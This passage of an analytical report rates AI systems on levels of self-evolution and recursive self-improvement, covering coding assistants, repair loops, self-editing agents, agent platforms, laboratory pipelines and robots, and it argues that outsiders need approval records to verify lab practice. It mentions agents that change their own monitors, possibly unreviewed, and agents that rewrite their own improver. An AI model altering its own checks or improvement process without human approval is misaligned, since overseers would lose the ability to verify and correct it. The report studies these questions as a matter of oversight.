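The laboratory changes far more than either of the others, but it gets the lowest level because people approve its main changes. The ranking is therefore badly misleading about everything except autonomy, which it gets right. One system clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every dimension, and the laboratory and the Darwin Gödel Machine are each lower than the other on at least one.

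Even a scale built on separate dimensions can rank levels arbitrarily once it gives each level a single number. On the robot scale, an L2 robot revises its learning procedure for one task, while an L3 robot improves at several tasks with a fixed procedure. Neither ability includes the other, so placing L3 above L2 is only a convention.

A composite score has a similar weakness. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores ten properties, including autonomy, generality and self-revision, and combines them with a weighted geometric mean:

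index = a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × … × a₁₀^w₁₀

Here each a is the score on one property and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal. A system that scores 0.8 on nine properties and 0.1 on self-revision gets 0.8^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.65. A system that scores 0.65 on all ten gets the same index, even though it can change itself fairly well and the first system barely can. Publishing the ten scores alongside the index would show this difference.

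A higher level isn't necessarily better either. Chen, Wang and Qu describe how early systems often revised their answers using only their own criticism, which made some answers worse. Newer systems mostly rely on outside signals, such as running the code, with people auditing the results. This change would count as a step down on a scale of autonomy, and Chen, Wang and Qu call it "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

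Autonomy also doesn't extend what a computer can solve in principle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* points out that an ordinary program with the same resources can simulate one that rewrites its own improver. The self-rewriting program may find answers much faster, but it can't decide problems that no ordinary program could.

Supporters of ladders reply that the field needs some common basis for comparison. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a similar problem with the word "agent". Researchers use it for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a long task alone and systems that adapt over time, although each kind needs different tests. But the paper responds with five separate dimensions, including autonomy and learning, so it supports shared definitions more than it supports a ladder.

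*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* makes a stronger case for using levels. Each of its upper levels keeps the abilities of the one below, so "L4" means that the system applies its own changes and can rewrite its improver. The most important step, from L3 to L4, depends on whether the system's capacity to improve can itself grow. A safety policy could use this step as a threshold, which would be harder with a profile of ten scores.

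The objection is right about whole companies and complicated products, where a single level hides too much. A ladder works much better when applied to one type of change at a time, such as prompt repairs, with a note on who approves the change and how far it reaches. *ZGCM-1* comes close to this by rating each task separately, since a single average would have hidden the gap between operations and design.

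### Placing the main classes of system

The next table separates the highest level in regular use from the highest level reached in a published experiment. "Regular use" includes use inside the company that built the system.

| Class | In regular use | In experiments | Deciding test | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Mostly 0 | 2 | Does the assistant start its next job with different prompts, tools or memory? | Assistants that save their own notes |
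| Production repair loops | Mostly 1 | 2 | Can a repair go live without a person's approval? | Ramp's agents, which change their own monitors |
| Self-editing research agents | No established case | 3 | Does the edited code help to make the next edit? | Models that edit their own weights |
| Agent platforms | 2 for skills and memory | 2, with parts of 3 | Does the live platform coordinate changes to many components, including its improver? | Skills that affect how the agent writes skills |
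| Laboratory pipelines | 1 for new models, possibly 2 or 3 for narrower loops | 2 or 3 | Can a new model or training method come into use without a person's decision? | MiniMax's harness loop |
| Robots | 0 or 1 | 2, with parts of 3 | Does the robot keep changes to how it learns that no person approved? | ENPIRE |

No class reaches level 4.

#### Coding assistants and repair loops

Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests involved little human interaction. Most of these changes wouldn't raise a coding assistant's level of self-evolution anyway, because they are to software other than the assistant.

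Saved notes are a doubtful case. If an assistant writes itself a note that a project's tests must run in a certain order, and reads the note before its next job, it has changed a lasting part of its harness. This is level 2 if no person approved the note, although the change may be too trivial to deserve the name. The definition sets no minimum size, and one bad note can affect hundreds of later jobs.

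Most repair loops in regular use, including those at LangChain and Ramp and the one for Tax AI, are at level 1. But if nobody reviews the changes that Ramp's agents make to their own monitors, Ramp has a level 2 process for monitors inside a level 1 process for code. ScienceClaw completed a level 2 loop for its skills and tools, but in an experiment rather than in regular use.

The cost of checking changes may help explain why companies have been slow to close these loops. Huxiu cites a study called RSI Tax, in which verification made up 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. Removing a human reviewer saves only the cost of that person's review, and the company may then need more automatic tests to replace it.

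#### Self-editing agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* clearly belong at level 3, since edited versions carry out later edits. Some newer systems are harder to place. Huxiu reports that AIDE² ran on its own for eight days and found seven improvements, and that ELITE raised a score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the base model. Both change their harnesses and keep the changes. Each is at level 3 if the changed harness also makes the next change, and at level 2 if a separate, fixed program does.

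ELITE's score doesn't help decide this. It is also a weaker sign of ability than it looks, given OpenAI's estimate of how many of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

*RSI-Env* (2026) provides a clearer example. An agent first updated its own harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train a new version of its model, and the score rose to 88.0%. The experiment meets the test for level 3 because the agent used its changed harness to make the next improvement, and it covers both the harness and the weights.

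This sequence doesn't show that the agent became better at improving itself, because the original agent might have trained an equally good model. *RSI-Env* also reports that gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere, and that giving the improvement work to a stronger outside model didn't reliably produce better results.

The weight-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues stops just short of level 3, because no edited model took part in making the next change.

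#### Agent platforms

Hermes Agent is the best example of a deployed platform that changes itself, because it writes and revises skills while people use it. It belongs at level 2 for skills and memory. Its level becomes less clear if it writes a skill about how to write skills, such as "test each new skill on two old tasks before saving it". That skill changes how the agent makes later changes, so the agent has used a tool its designers intended for ordinary work to edit a small part of its improver.

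MOSS and Dalek can make deeper changes, but neither starts and coordinates them across a live platform, so neither reaches level 4.

#### Laboratory pipelines

An AI laboratory and its models, taken together, come closest to level 4 in scope. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies are close to fully handing over the execution of their research to AI. AI now writes most of their research code, generates and filters training data, and supplies the reward signal for later stages of training. The reward signal matters most for self-reference because it helps determine what the next model learns to do.

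OpenAI's development of new models remains at level 1 because its staff still make the main decisions, even when AI carries out the work. Of the 99 individual ratings in *ZGCM-1*, only one was L5, the level at which AI also sets the research goals.

Narrower loops may be at higher levels. MiniMax's harness loop was at level 2 if the model worked on a separate harness, and at level 3 if the model ran in the harness it edited. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's systems would count as level 2 only if the winning programs went into use without an engineer's approval.

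Work on hardware is even harder to place. Huxiu reports that AI improved OpenAI's chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The better designs could improve AI in turn, but only after someone manufactures the chips and runs models on them.

#### Robots

Many robots that seem to improve themselves are at level 0, because they correct only the current attempt. Han and colleagues give the example of RoboMonkey, which proposes several actions and checks them before choosing one. Other systems keep what they learn. RoboCat and RECAP update a robot's control policy from experience, and Learning While Deploying shares experience across a fleet.

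These retained updates qualify for level 2 only if no person approves each one. *Who Improves the Robot?* finds that people still design most training pipelines and choose which updates to adopt, so ordinary practice is at level 1. ENPIRE goes further by letting an agent revise the programs that develop a robot's policy. This meets part of the test for level 3, because the revised program affects how the robot learns. To meet the whole test, the system must also keep the revision and use it to make later changes.

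*Who Improves the Robot?* concludes that no published work yet demonstrates recursive self-improvement in robots by its definition. Evidence from a physics simulator counts under that definition, so the cost of experiments with real robots can't be the only reason. Few studies let a system change its improvement procedure, and fewer test whether the new procedure is better.

### What laboratories don't publish

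The placements for laboratories are the least certain, because Chen, Wang and Qu could study laboratory practice only through what the companies publish. They describe this as a censoring effect on the most advanced part of the field. Anthropic notes that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up development inside a company, so they don't supply what the companies leave out.

The companies publish totals for how much of their work involves AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the company's work. That corresponds to AL3 or above on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), but it doesn't show how much of the work, if any, is at AL5. A total can also hide a small but important loop. If agents improved one training tool without human approval, and that tool made up 1% of the company's work,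 the total would barely change, but the loop would be at level 2 or 3 of self-evolution.

The totals are also rising quickly, so a judgement based on an account from the spring may already be out of date. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in November 2026, up from 3.1 in mid-August. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the merged code by November, compared with more than 80% in May.

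But AI doing more of the work doesn't by itself mean a higher level. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A laboratory could meet that definition at level 1, with agents doing nearly all the work and people approving the important steps. Faster work does make those approvals harder to keep up with, as it did at the software company whose reviewers fell behind on its pull requests.

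Unpublished work is more likely to raise the placements than to lower them, because published experiments already establish that level 3 is possible. Level 3 systems could already be in regular use, or a laboratory could have automated more of the improvement loop than it has announced. But companies have a commercial reason to publicise impressive results.

The public evidence is good enough to place most research agents and open-source platforms within one level. For laboratories, it shows only that the companies say people still make the main decisions about new models, and that nothing they have published contradicts this. To check, an outsider would need records of each change to the training code, data and evaluators, showing who approved it or that it went into use without approval.
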